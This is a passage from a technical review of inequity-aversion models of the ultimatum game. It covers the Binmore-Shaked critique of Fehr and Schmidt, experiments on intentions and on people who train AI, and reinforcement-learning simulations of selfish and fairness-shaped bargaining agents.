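Shaked's main charge is that Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of their weights instead of measuring them. Any β from 0.5 up to 1 would have fitted the proposers who offered half. Fehr and Schmidt picked 0.6, which also suited two other experiments they wanted to explain. In one, several responders competed for a single offer, and the theory fits the results only if enough people have a β below 0.83. In the other, people could punish those who gave nothing to a common fund, and the theory fits only if the β of the proposers who offered half is at least 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that the people with the most guilt had the most envy, which cannot be established from separate figures for offers and refusals. Shaked argues that experiments which helped to select the weights cannot also count as evidence for them.

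Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's theory as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the weights to suit new data, because three later papers on employment contracts replaced the original four types of people with two. In those papers, 60% of people are selfish and 40% have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

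Fehr and Schmidt replied in *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), which circulated before the critique was published. They say they never claimed to have found the only mix of types that fits. They had called their original exercise a crude first test. They say they cut the number of types from four to two because the contract games are very tedious to solve with four, and that they then used the same two types in all three papers.

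In the ultimatum game, however, the change alters the prediction, even though the average α is nearly the same (0.85 with four types and 0.80 with two). With four types, a selfish proposer offers a third of the sum. With two types, the envious 40% of responders refuse anything below 40 units, so a selfish proposer earns 60 on average whether it offers 40 or nothing, and the theory no longer predicts which it will choose.

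It is also unclear whether individuals have stable weights. In one contract experiment, an employer could pay a voluntary bonus after seeing how hard an employee had worked. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that many employers paid a bonus for a given effort on one occasion and withheld it on another. They defend the theory as a model of averages. In this experiment, it predicted average effort well (5.4, against an actual 5.2) but the average bonus poorly (6.2, against an actual 10.4). Similarly, in experiments that measure people's weights and then follow the same people through several games, the weights predict a group's behaviour better than an individual's.

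Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behaviour by social norms. In their account, people bring many norms into the laboratory, and the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. The norm lasts if following it is close to a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, people drift towards an equilibrium as they gain experience. In a later rejoinder, they cite the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Somewhat fewer than half of newcomers betray their partner, but about 90% do so after about ten trials. A fixed dislike of inequality does not by itself explain this change, although people may also be learning what to expect of others.

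Fehr and Schmidt object that the norm account is too flexible. Every split of the sum is a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, so one can always find a norm to fit the result. Inequity aversion rules out some outcomes, since it predicts that no proposer offers more than half to a single responder and that the responder gets everything when proposers compete. They cite an experiment by Roth and colleagues in four countries, where splits were fairly equal without competition and the responder took practically the whole sum when proposers competed.

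The critique casts more doubt on the estimated weights than on the formula. Envy raises the smallest offer people will accept, and Binmore and Shaked also accept that social preferences are real. But a programmer who sets α to 0.6 because "humans have an α of 0.6" is relying on an average across tasks, people and modelling choices. It makes more sense to run a simulation over a wide range of weights and check whether the result holds.

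### Offers and intentions

People care what else the proposer could have done, but the Fehr-Schmidt formula does not account for this. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* with a small ultimatum game, in which the proposer chooses between two ways to split 10 units. One option always gives the responder 2, and the experimenters vary the other. *Acute nicotine improves social decision-making* describes a later computerised version with €10 and the same four possible splits.

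| What the proposer could have offered instead | Responders who refused the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 0 | 9% |

Under the formula, anyone who refuses 2 out of 10 has an α above one third. An experimenter would attribute such an α to 44% of people from the first row alone, but to only 9% from the last row alone. The payoffs are the same in each row, so most of the refusals in the first row must come from something other than the gap between payoffs. Some people do seem to dislike the gap itself, since 18% refused even when the proposer had no better offer to make.

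Fehr and Schmidt (2006) review models of reciprocity, in which people want to reward kindness and punish unkindness. A person's utility in these models depends on what both players receive and on beliefs about why the other player acted. A reward of this kind is much harder to program. The agent would at least have to observe the offers that the proposer could have made but didn't, and the usual record of last round's actions doesn't include them.

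In a standard ultimatum game, the proposer can always offer half, so an estimate of α from that game reflects both dislike of inequality and resentment that the proposer chose to offer less. This may matter little if the agent will play the same game, but it could make the agent too quick to refuse in a negotiation where the other side has little room to offer more.

Responses also depend on who makes the offer, but the evidence on how is mixed. According to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*, responders reject unfair offers significantly less often when they believe that a computer made them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, trace this finding to a 2003 study by Sanfey and colleagues, who argued that an offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. But they also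 describe two studies from 2025 with the opposite result. Borthakur and colleagues found that people refuse low offers more often from an AI system than from a person, and Dvorak and colleagues found that people demand more when a language model makes the offer. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people may now treat an AI's offer as a decision by whoever is using it. Refusals between people therefore do not reliably predict how people will treat a bargaining agent.

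### Learning another person's aversion to inequality

People can also change how they respond to offers after learning someone else's preferences. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) studied offers that favour the responder, which people rarely refuse. They offered 200 Americans, recruited online, between about 10 and 90 cents out of a dollar. The participants first responded for themselves. They then made 100 decisions on behalf of another responder, the "teacher", and learned after each one whether the teacher would have accepted. Finally, they responded for themselves again.

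Half of the participants had a teacher who tended to refuse only offers below 50 cents. The other half had a teacher who also tended to refuse offers above 50. By the final phase, the rejection rate had risen more in the second group than in the first, by 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 points for offers of 90 cents. The second group's fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point on a seven-point scale relative to the first group's.

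The researchers then compared models of how participants learned what the teacher wanted. In the simple reinforcement learning models, a participant keeps separate values for accepting and refusing each kind of offer and raises a value when the choice matches the teacher's. In the model that fitted best, the participant instead estimates the teacher's α and β. For example, a teacher might refuse an offer that gives them 70 cents and the proposer 30, which would put the teacher ahead by 40. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, refusing makes sense only if 70 − 40β is below 0, so the participant moves the estimate of β towards a figure above 1.75.

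The models' predictions differ most for offers that the participant has not seen the teacher judge. A teacher with a β above 1.75 would also refuse 90 cents, since refusing that offer requires only a β above 1.125. A model that stores a separate value for each offer does not link the two. In a second experiment, also with 200 people, the researchers therefore gave no feedback on the most extreme offers. The rejection rate for 90 cents still changed by 12 percentage points more in the group whose teacher disliked being ahead. The model that infers preferences again fitted best, including better than a reinforcement learning model that generalizes to similar offers.

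The journal's editors rated the evidence in the study by Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues "incomplete", largely because no group played without a teacher. One reviewer points out that the difference for 90 cents in the second experiment arose because the group whose teacher accepted such offers refused them less often, while the other group did not change significantly. Participants may therefore have learned not to refuse, rather than learned guilt. The same reviewer objects that a reinforcement learner could generalise without representing the teacher's preferences, by learning how much weight to give features of an offer, such as each side's payment. Under the preferred model, a participant who starts out accepting an offer can also never learn to refuse it more than half the time, even if the teacher refuses it three times in four, because the model's estimate moves towards the value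 at which accepting and refusing are equally good.

The experiment gives designers a reason to estimate a few weights from human choices rather than copy the choices offer by offer, because the weights also apply to offers that nobody has made yet. But refusing an offer in one's own favour requires a β above 1, which can make an agent destroy its own units in other games. The researchers allowed β to be as high as 10, which is reasonable for describing a participant's guess about a teacher but dangerous in an agent's reward.

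### People who know that they are training an agent

Using human choices as training data assumes that people choose as they normally would. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this in five experiments with the ultimatum game. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their answers would train AI. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU, reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money, and continued to do so after being told that the training had ended.

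In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people gave up money to train an AI to be fair even when they would never meet it and so could not benefit from its fairness later. In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), they told some participants that the AI would respond to proposals the participants would make in a later session. Such a participant earns most by accepting low offers, which brings in money at once and trains the AI to accept low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI.

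Choices made under these conditions would give too high an α for predicting ordinary bargaining. Suppose a person normally accepts 20 units but refuses them when training an AI, and accepts 30 in both cases. The person's normal choices imply an α of at most 0.33, while the choices made in training imply one between 0.33 and 0.75. An agent with the higher α would turn down deals that the same person would take. Treiman and colleagues describe this difference as people building their biases into AI. But the participants may have refused deliberately, since someone can accept a poor offer and still think that a machine should refuse it. A designer has to decide whether the agent should bargain as people do or as they want it to, and collect the choices accordingly.

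### What people consider appropriate from an agent

Niszczota and Antoniou asked about approval directly. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of an action matched the most common rating, so they reported what they thought others considered appropriate. The ratings run from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every whole-pound split of £10 in the dictator game. The person dividing the money either chose the split or left the choice to a large language model. People rated an equal split highest in both cases, but they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model chose them. The largest gap was 0.21, for giving away £4. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower, so much of the disapproval seems to be about delegating the choice, and a fairness term in the reward would not remove it.

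In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. Overall, they did not rate refusals by a language model significantly differently from refusals by a person. For the lowest offers, they rated the model's refusals about 0.1 lower, but these differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven offers. So people seem willing to let a responder agent turn down money on its user's behalf, as a positive α makes it do.

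People thought refusing a low offer was no more appropriate when the offer came from the language model than when it came from a human. But they rated refusing an offer of more than half as 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when the model made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such an offer seems unfair to the person the model represents. The Fehr-Schmidt formula already gives a proposer no reason to offer more than half.

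These are ratings of single decisions by people in two rich Western countries, and Niszczota and Antoniou did not observe anyone bargaining. Even so, setting β to match what people approve of would produce a different agent from setting it to match what they do. In the dictator game, people most approve of an equal split, and an agent whose reward follows the formula will reliably make one only if its β is above 0.5. Nunnari and Pozzi estimate a mean β of 0.331 from people's actual choices, and an agent with that β would keep everything.

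## Simulations of agents that maximise only their own payoff

Anyone who adds a fairness term to an agent's reward needs to know what split the agent would reach without it. By backward induction, selfish agents should end up at 99/1. In simulations, their splits range from nearly that lopsided to equal, depending on how fast each side learns, how much it values later rounds and what it can observe. Because the reward is the agent's own material payoff, a rising training curve means the agent is getting more units.

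### What a refusal costs and what it brings

A responder that refuses 30 units loses 30 units at once. It gains something only if the proposer then raises its offer, which happens later, if at all. Suppose the same two agents play every round in fixed roles, and the proposer would switch from 30 to 50 for good after *k* refusals. A responder that always accepts can expect a discounted total of 30/(1 − γ), and one that holds out can expect γᵏ × 50/(1 − γ). Holding out is better when

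γᵏ > 30/50 = 0.6.

If one refusal is enough, holding out is worthwhile only when γ exceeds 0.6. At a γ of 0.9, it is worthwhile if it takes up to four refusals. Against an offer of 10, the limit rises to 15, because the responder gives up less with each refusal and gains more at the end.

A learning agent must discover this by trial and error. Once a responder usually accepts, it refuses only when exploring, in about one round in a hundred. If the next offer is no better, the refusal lowers the responder's estimate of the value of high thresholds. With three thresholds to choose from, two of which would block an offer of 30, the chance of refusing four times in a row through exploration alone is about two in a billion. The responder therefore loses payoff from isolated refusals but almost never experiences the results of a run of them, so it can learn to accept any offer.

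A selfish responder has less reason to refuse low offers when its partners change. If it meets a new proposer every round, a proposer that raises its offers after being refused will make the better offer to someone else, so even a far-sighted responder has little reason to refuse.

But when the responder refuses a low offer, the proposer loses far more than the responder does. At a 90/10 split, the responder loses 10 units and the proposer loses 90. The proposer therefore has a stronger incentive to change its behaviour, and if it raises its offers before the responder learns to accept low ones, the split can settle well short of the extreme.

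### Proposers who learn before responders give in

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated learners much simpler than Q-learners. Each agent has a number, called a propensity, for each strategy, and chooses a strategy with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total propensity. It then adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it used. The agent has no state and no discount factor, so a responder cannot refuse an offer now to get more later.

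In their version of the ultimatum game, rescaled to 100 units, proposers can offer any multiple of 10 from 10 to 90. An agent might start with a propensity of 11.1 for each of its nine strategies, which gives each an 11% chance. If a proposer offers 40 and the responder accepts, the proposer earns 60 and its chance of offering 40 again rises to 44%. If a responder accepts an offer of 10, the chance that it uses the same threshold again rises only to 19%. A refusal leaves both agents' propensities unchanged. Proposers therefore move quickly towards moderate offers, while responders learn slowly that accepting 10 is better than getting nothing, and have few chances to learn it once proposers rarely offer 10.

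Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations of this game from random starting propensities, each with one proposer and one responder. In one version, agents permanently drop any strategy whose probability falls below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, the proposer's most likely offer was 10 in only five of the 100 runs. It was most often 40, and the average offer was also about 40. In 18 runs it was 60 or more, so selfish learning can favour the responder.

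The result changes in a version where agents keep experimenting and gradually forget. 
In this version, 5% of each payoff goes to the neighbouring strategies, so a proposer that offers 40 will occasionally try 30. All propensities also shrink by 0.1% per round, which stops old experience from outweighing new experience. After 100,000 rounds, the most likely offer was 20 in 80 runs and 10 in another 12 runs. Roth and Erev continued five runs to a million rounds, and all five reached the lowest offer. The versions behave much alike for the first several thousand rounds. Two researchers could therefore report opposite results for the same agents if one stopped the simulation after 1,000 rounds and the other after a million.

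Slow learning in general does not explain the moderate offers, because the same learners quickly reach very unequal outcomes in other games. In one, two players can contribute to a shared good, but only the larger contribution counts. In equilibrium the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for everything and earns $0.42. By round 300, the median first player contributed nothing over 90% of the time. The difference seems to come from the first player's alternative. If it contributes everything, it earns only $0.42, so contributing nothing is better even if the second player pays just 12% of the time. A proposer in the ultimatum game has a much better alternative, since it can offer 40 and keep 60. Selfish learning should therefore produce more unequal outcomes in negotiations where the stronger side has no moderate offer worth making.

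Roth and Erev also based their learners' starting propensities on the choices that people in four countries made in the first two rounds of an experiment. In the simulations based on Israeli players, the most common offer fell from 50 to 40 after about four rounds. In those based on Slovenian players, it usually stayed at 50 for 1,000 rounds. People in the two countries had diverged in the same way over ten rounds. The learning rule includes no concern for fairness, but the starting propensities come from people who may well have cared about it. Roth and Erev do not explain those first choices.

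### Noise among responders

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, come to a similar conclusion about large populations. In their model, a strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average and declines when it earns less. They show that this can describe learning as well as biological evolution. The players divide a sum of 40, so the possible offers are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and so on when rescaled to 100 units. If every strategy is equally common at the start, proposers end up offering 22.5 of the 100.

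This could be an artefact, because low offers die out before responders have learned to accept them. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise by having a small fraction of each population learn to play as if it were in some other game, so that it chooses each strategy with equal probability. Low offers then never disappear. The final offer depends mainly on which population is noisier, even when both are only slightly noisy.

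| Noise among responders, compared with proposers | Final offer out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 2.5 |
| 10 times lower | 5 to 7.5 |
| Equal | 17.5 |
| 10 times higher | 22.5 |

Noise in proposers and noise in responders have opposite effects. Noisy proposers keep making low offers, so responders learn that refusing lowers their payoff. When responders are noisy, they keep refusing low offers, and proposers learn that these offers fail. If nearly every proposer offers 22.5, a responder earns almost the same with any threshold up to 22.5, so even a little noise can keep many responders at the higher of these thresholds.

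In a smaller version of the game, the proposer either splits four units equally, which the responder always accepts, or tries to keep three, which the responder can refuse. The equal split is better for the proposer as long as fewer than two-thirds of responders would accept the low offer. When low offers are rare, whether responders would accept one hardly affects their payoff, so noise pulls them towards accepting half the time. This is below two-thirds, so the equal split remains the better choice. The fair outcome survives here only if responders are about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. It also depends on the payoffs, since a 50% chance of acceptance would make the low offer worthwhile if the proposer could keep five units instead of three.

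Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier because they have less at stake when offers are low, and so less reason to pay attention. When they made the noise depend on the stakes, the final offer was 22.5 for all 16 combinations of settings they tried. They warn against attaching much importance to that exact number, which changes with the kind of mistakes responders make. They also expect random shocks to lead eventually to the lowest offer, but think this would take too long to matter in experiments.

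A programmer can easily remove this protection by accident. Reinforcement learners usually explore at a fixed rate regardless of the stakes, and researchers normally give the proposer and the responder the same rate. A responder whose exploration declines faster than the proposer's would correspond to the less noisy population in the table.

Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2025), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, describe a general prediction of learning models that proposers stop making small offers sooner than responders stop rejecting them. Speeding up learning equally on both sides need not change the split, but a responder that learns faster than the proposer may end up with less.

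### Responders who look ahead

The learners above do not condition their choices on the previous round. Q-learners can, which gives a selfish responder another reason to refuse an offer. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, where offers and thresholds are 30, 50 or 80, the two agents take turns as proposer, and each has a separate Q-table for each role. Zheng and colleagues let the agents play 100 million rounds before measuring, and average the results over 100 runs.

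With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, about 80 to 85% of offers and thresholds are 50, and nearly all the rest are 30. The agents thus settle mostly on equal splits, although their reward is only their own payoff.

The outcome depends on both η and γ. With η still at 0.1 but γ at 0.1, responders are too short-sighted to refuse, and the agents settle on an offer of 30 and a threshold of 30. With both at 0.9, each new experience replaces 90% of the old estimate, and the agents move between several outcomes. With η at 0.9 and γ at 0.1, responders accept anything, but proposers forget so quickly that their offers are close to random, and some offer 80.

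The size of the low offer also matters. When it is 10 instead of 30, almost all play is fair. At 25, about 80% of play is fair, and at 45, fair and low play are about equally common. This fits the calculation above, in which a single successful refusal is worthwhile if γ exceeds the low offer divided by 50. That threshold is 0.2 for an offer of 10, 0.5 for 25 and 0.9 for 45, and γ is 0.9 in these simulations. Changing the high offer makes little difference, since agents soon stop using it.

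These figures describe single rounds. Low offers make a round unequal, but neither agent earns more over time because the agents alternate roles. Two agents that always play 30 receive 70 and 30 units in turn, an average of 50 each. When Zheng and colleagues fixed the roles, offers and thresholds followed the same pattern, but fixed roles make the inequality last. If 80 to 85% of deals give the responder 50 units and the rest give it 30, the responder averages 46 or 47 units and the proposer 53 or 54. The results also held in a population of 50 agents arranged in a line, each playing with its two neighbours, and fair play again exceeded 80%.

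### How a pair moves from one split to another

Learning happens in two phases. At first, all nine combinations of offer and threshold occur. Responders soon give up the threshold of 80, because it blocks most deals. Proposers then give up the offer of 80, because cheaper offers work as well. An offer of 30 combined with a threshold of 50 earns nothing for either agent and also disappears. After about 60,000 rounds, almost every deal succeeds and three combinations remain:

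| Offer | Threshold | What tends to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | The proposer lowers its offer to 30 |
| 30 | 30 | Both move to 50, or both stay at 30 |
| 50 | 50 | Both usually stay at 50 |

The first combination is unstable because the proposer can learn that the responder would accept less. The responder could protect itself by raising its threshold to 50, but this would not immediately increase its payoff, since it receives 50 units with either threshold. As long as it keeps the lower threshold, each successful round reinforces that choice. By the time the proposer lowers its offer, the responder has learned to accept the smaller amount.

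From the second combination, a responder with a high γ may try a threshold of 50 because it has learned that an equal deal would be worth more in the long run. The deal fails, and the state becomes an offer of 30 with a threshold of 50. Zheng and colleagues raised exploration from one round in a hundred to one in ten and found that, with η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the agents moved from this state to an equal deal more than 70% of the time. If the proposer instead keeps offering 30, the responder goes back to accepting it.

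Equal deals can also break down. A responder with a threshold of 50 may lower it to 30 while exploring, which doesn't reduce its payoff as long as the offer is still 50. The proposer then learns to offer less, and the pair can end up with low deals. Gale and colleagues' populations have the same weakness, since being willing to refuse low offers earns the responder nothing when no one makes them. Here, however, the responder can recover by refusing again.

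These moves between low and equal deals occur mainly early in a run, because exploration rarely changes the estimates once they have settled. An average of 80 to 85% therefore mostly reflects how many pairs settled on fair deals, rather than how often each pair makes them. A researcher who ran a single simulation could easily get a pair that splits 70/30 indefinitely and conclude that these settings produce unfair agents.

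Zheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pursuit of long-term reward is enough to explain fairness in people. Their agents need tens of thousands of rounds, mostly against the same opponent, while people refuse low offers after a few rounds against strangers they will never knowingly meet again. Gale and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits into the laboratory that they formed in everyday bargaining, where a reputation for toughness is useful. Selfish learning might then have produced the habit of refusing low offers, but Zheng and colleagues' simulation cannot show whether people refuse because of such a habit or because they dislike inequality.

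### A boundary that does not fit

Zheng and colleagues also derive a formula for the learning rate at which the proposer changes its offer. Suppose a proposer has settled on keeping 70 units per round, worth 70/(1 − γ) in the long run, and could instead settle on 50, worth 50/(1 − γ). The responder then refuses once. The proposer earns nothing in that round and expects equal deals afterwards, so its estimate for the low offer falls to

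(1 − η) × 70/(1 − γ) + η × γ × 50/(1 − γ).

Setting this equal to 50/(1 − γ) and measuring payoffs as fractions of the sum gives

η = 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ).

The paper's own example of a boundary case has η = 0.12 and γ = 0.6, where fair and low play each occur in about half of the simulated rounds. But for γ = 0.6 the formula gives a boundary of η = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, which is about four times too high. For γ = 0.9 it gives η = 0.8, although fair play already dominates at η = 0.1.

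The formula also has the wrong direction if it is supposed to separate low play from fair play. A proposer gives way after a single refusal when η is above the line, whereas the simulations produce the most fairness when η is low. Zheng and colleagues report a good match with their simulations, but they compare the line with a different outcome, in which the proposer offers 50 and the responder would have accepted 30. That outcome persists when η is high because one failed deal is enough to make the proposer offer more than the responder demands. So the formula seems to describe when proposers overreact to a refusal.

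The responder's break-even point fits the example better. With a low offer of 30, one successful refusal is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.6, which is the γ in the boundary case. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores the learning rate and assumes the proposer gives in at once. Zheng and colleagues could not derive a condition for the responder with their own method. They considered a responder that receives a better offer by chance, which gives it no reason to change its threshold, rather than one that refuses in order to get a better offer.

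The formula still helps explain why settled pairs rarely change. With η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, one refusal lowers the proposer's estimate for the low offer from 700 to 675, while an equal offer is worth 500. It would take 16 such refusals to make the proposer change its offer in that state, but a selfish responder would be worse off if it refused more than four times.

### What the proposer can observe

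In the simulations by Zheng and colleagues, the proposer knows the responder's last threshold even when the responder accepted the offer. A real proposer usually learns only whether its offer was accepted. Zhang and colleagues, from the same research group, gave the proposer less information in part of their 2026 study of a separate fairness reward. The proposer observed only its own last offer, so it had three states instead of nine. The responder still observed both actions, the roles were fixed, and η and γ were again 0.1 and 0.9.

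When neither agent received a fairness reward, play settled entirely on the low offer. The responder received 30 units, whereas with the fuller state and the same goals it would receive 46 or 47 on average.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the information in the state but do not explain how it produces the change. A likely explanation is that the proposer can no longer base its next offer on whether the responder refused the last one. With the fuller state, it can learn to offer 30 after the responder has accepted 30, and 50 after the responder has refused 30. These two situations look the same when the state contains only the proposer's last offer. The proposer still loses a round's payoff when the responder refuses, but this only slightly lowers a single estimate that also reflects all the rounds in which the responder accepted 30.

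Suppose again that the proposer values continued low offers at 700 and equal ones at 500. After a refusal, it is still in the state "my last offer was 30", which it values at 700. The new estimate is therefore 0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 700), or 693. Each refusal lowers the estimate by 1%, so it would take 34 refusals in a row to bring it below 500, and no responder with a γ of 0.9 would gain from refusing for that long.

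Neither study tests the middle case, in which the proposer remembers its last offer and whether the responder accepted it. Such a proposer could respond to a refusal, but it couldn't detect that a responder who accepted 50 would also have accepted 30. It might well be fairer than the proposers in both studies.

In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) call the choice of state central to how these learners behave. They report that in the prisoner's dilemma, as in bargaining, changing what the two players observe changes the outcome significantly, especially when one observes more than the other. Cooperation in that game is also highest when η is low and γ is high. Near the boundary between cooperation and betrayal, two players who learn in the same way can end up with very different payoffs.

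### When selfish learning becomes lopsided

The results for Q-learners with a low offer of 30 can be set side by side:

| η | γ | What the proposer observes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Last offer and threshold | 80 to 85% equal offers, the rest low |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Last offer and threshold | Low offers |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Last offer and threshold | Unstable mix of low and equal offers |
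| 0.9 | 0.1 | Last offer and threshold | Low thresholds, offers close to random |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Its own last offer only | Low offers |

Selfish agents learn unequal splits when refusing a low offer does not increase the responder's payoff within its time horizon. A low discount factor γ shortens that horizon. A proposer takes longer to raise its offers if it cannot recognise a refusal or has long succeeded with low offers. Changing partners can remove the benefit of refusing altogether. When none of these obstacles is present, self-interest alone can produce an equal split most of the time.

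The three-offer game probably makes fairness look easier to achieve than it is. The next offer below 50 is 30, so a responder whose refusal restores the offer of 50 gains 20 units in each later round. If the proposer could offer 49, the responder would lose 49 units by refusing and gain only one unit in each later round. Even if a single refusal restored the offer of 50, refusing would be worthwhile only if γ exceeded 0.98. The same problem arises at 48 and 47, so a proposer might get a responder to accept less and less, one unit at a time. An envious responder with an α of 0.6 would stop this decline at 27.3 units. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the small number of options as a limitation and suggest using neural networks for a continuous version.

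How much a fairness term appears to increase equal offers depends on the selfish agents used for comparison. With the fuller state and a γ of 0.9, selfish agents already make equal offers 80 to 85% of the time, so the term can add at most 15 to 20 percentage points. With the reduced state, the same term could appear to raise equal offers from 0 to 100%. Measuring its effect therefore requires selfish agents with the same learning rate, discount factor, state and set of offers.

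### Groups of responders and neural networks

Selfish learning can also help or hurt responders, depending on how many of them must accept an offer. *Learning to be Fair in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games* (Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2016) applied Roth and Erev's learning rule to a population of 50 agents. One agent in each group makes an offer to all the others, who share it equally if enough of them accept. If one acceptance is enough, proposers offer less as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who accepts. If everyone has to accept, proposers offer more, because they have to satisfy the most demanding responder.

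Responders' thresholds rise with group size under every rule. Each responder receives a smaller part of the offer, so it has less to lose by refusing and learns more slowly to accept. The same mechanism kept offers moderate in Roth and Erev's two-player game. But the higher offers are still far from equal. Santos and colleagues treat an offer of half the sum as fair, by analogy with two players. In a group of five dividing 100 units, such an offer leaves the proposer with 50 and each of the four responders with 12.5, whereas equal shares would require an offer of 80.

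Neural networks can learn to use threats as well. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to make offers and another to decide which offers to accept, in negotiations where the two sides alternate offers. The agents sometimes obtained fairer results with threats that a rational opponent would dismiss. Chang compares this to the value of a reputation in evolutionary models. A learner responds to what happened when it made similar offers before, so even a threat that would be irrational to carry out can work, as long as the other side has carried it out often enough. In self-play, where both sides learn together, Chang's agents learned to cooperate in a game that allowed them to accrue interest.

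## Simulations in which inequality is subtracted from the reward

In 2008, de Jong and colleagues subtracted the Fehr-Schmidt penalties from the rewards of learners in the ultimatum game and the demand game, apparently for the first time in bargaining. Earlier work by Verbeeck and others had borrowed only the idea behind the penalties. *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, reports that agents in that earlier work chose worse actions for a while when they were doing well, to let the others catch up. Researchers still use the subtraction method, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* includes agents trained this way as a baseline.

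### A learner with a continuous range of demands

The Q-learners in the previous section chose between three offers. De Jong and colleagues wanted agents that could demand any amount, so they used continuous-action learning automata. Such an automaton stores only the mean μ and spread σ of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over possible demands. Its demands cluster around the mean, and the spread sets how far from the mean it usually explores. It has no memory of earlier rounds and no discount factor, so it cannot give up units now to get more later.

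In each round, the automaton draws a trial demand *x* from the bell curve. It then needs to know the shaped reward for both demands, u(μ) and u(x). If the trial demand did better than the mean, the mean moves towards it, and if it did worse, the mean moves away:

new μ = μ + η × (u(x) − u(μ))/σ × (x − μ)/σ.

The spread changes too:

new σ = σ + η × (u(x) − u(μ))/σ × [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1] − ηK(σ − σₘᵢₙ).

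The square bracket is positive when the trial demand lies more than one spread from the mean. A good demand that far out makes the automaton explore more widely, while a good demand closer to the mean makes it explore less. The last term steadily shrinks the spread towards a minimum, so the automaton eventually settles. De Jong and colleagues set the learning rate η to 0.05, K to 0.1 and the minimum spread to 0.00001.

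Suppose a proposer with a guilt weight β of 0.3 has a mean demand of 50 units and a spread of 5, and tries keeping 60. Its shaped reward is 50 for the equal split and 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54 for keeping 60. The mean rises by 0.05 × 4/5 × 10/5 = 0.08, to 50.08, and the spread grows to about 5.1. If β is 0.7, the shaped reward for keeping 60 is 46, so the same learning rule lowers the mean to 49.92.

The requirement of two rewards per round is hard to meet outside a simulation, because a negotiator who demands 60 units does not find out what would have happened if it had demanded 50. Rodríguez, Vrancx and colleagues, in *A reinforcement learning approach to coordinate exploration with limited communication*, call this requirement "infeasible in many practical settings". They use another kind of automaton, which needs only the reward for the action it took. It stores a probability curve over the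 possible actions and raises the curve around those that brought a reward, which takes more computation.

### The cliff at the rejection point

The convergence proof for the automata that de Jong and colleagues used assumes that the reward changes smoothly with the demand, which isn't true in the ultimatum game. A responder with an α of 0.6 accepts as long as the proposer keeps no more than 72.7 units. Up to that point, the shaped reward of a proposer with a β of 0.3 rises with the demand, reaching 59.1. If the proposer demands more, the responder refuses and the reward drops to 0, so the best demand is right at the discontinuity.

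Suppose the proposer has almost found this demand, with a mean of 72.72 and a spread of 0.01, and tries 72.73. The trial earns 0 and the mean earns 59.1. The formula divides this difference by the small spread, so the mean falls by about 295 units, to −223. De Jong and colleagues observed mean demands as low as minus one million. The mean can also jump upwards. In an example from *Human-inspired computational fairness* (de Jong and Tuyls, 2010), two agents bargain over 10 units, and a single update raises one agent's mean demand from 5 to 80 million.

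To prevent such jumps, de Jong and colleagues limit the difference between the two rewards to at most σ in either direction. In the example with the 72.73 trial, the mean then falls by only 0.05. They say that this limit hardly ever matters away from the cliff, which is true for a proposer who is ahead. Each further unit adds 0.4 to its shaped reward, so the limit applies only when the trial is more than 2.5σ from the mean, or about once in 80 rounds. But an agent that is behind in the demand game gains 1.6 for each unit it adds to its claim if the other claim stays the same, so the limit applies in more than half of rounds. The agent still learns in the right direction, but more slowly.

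Beyond the cliff, if the responder would refuse both the mean demand and the trial demand, both earn 0 and the mean stays where it is. The spread keeps shrinking, so the automaton becomes even less likely to try an acceptable demand. As a second repair, de Jong and colleagues reward a failed trial for being lower than the mean. If the mean is 80 and the trial is 77, the trial counts as 3 instead of 0, and the mean moves down. A failed trial of 83 still counts as 0. The programmer has therefore built asking for less after a refusal into the reward, so the automaton does not discover it for itself.

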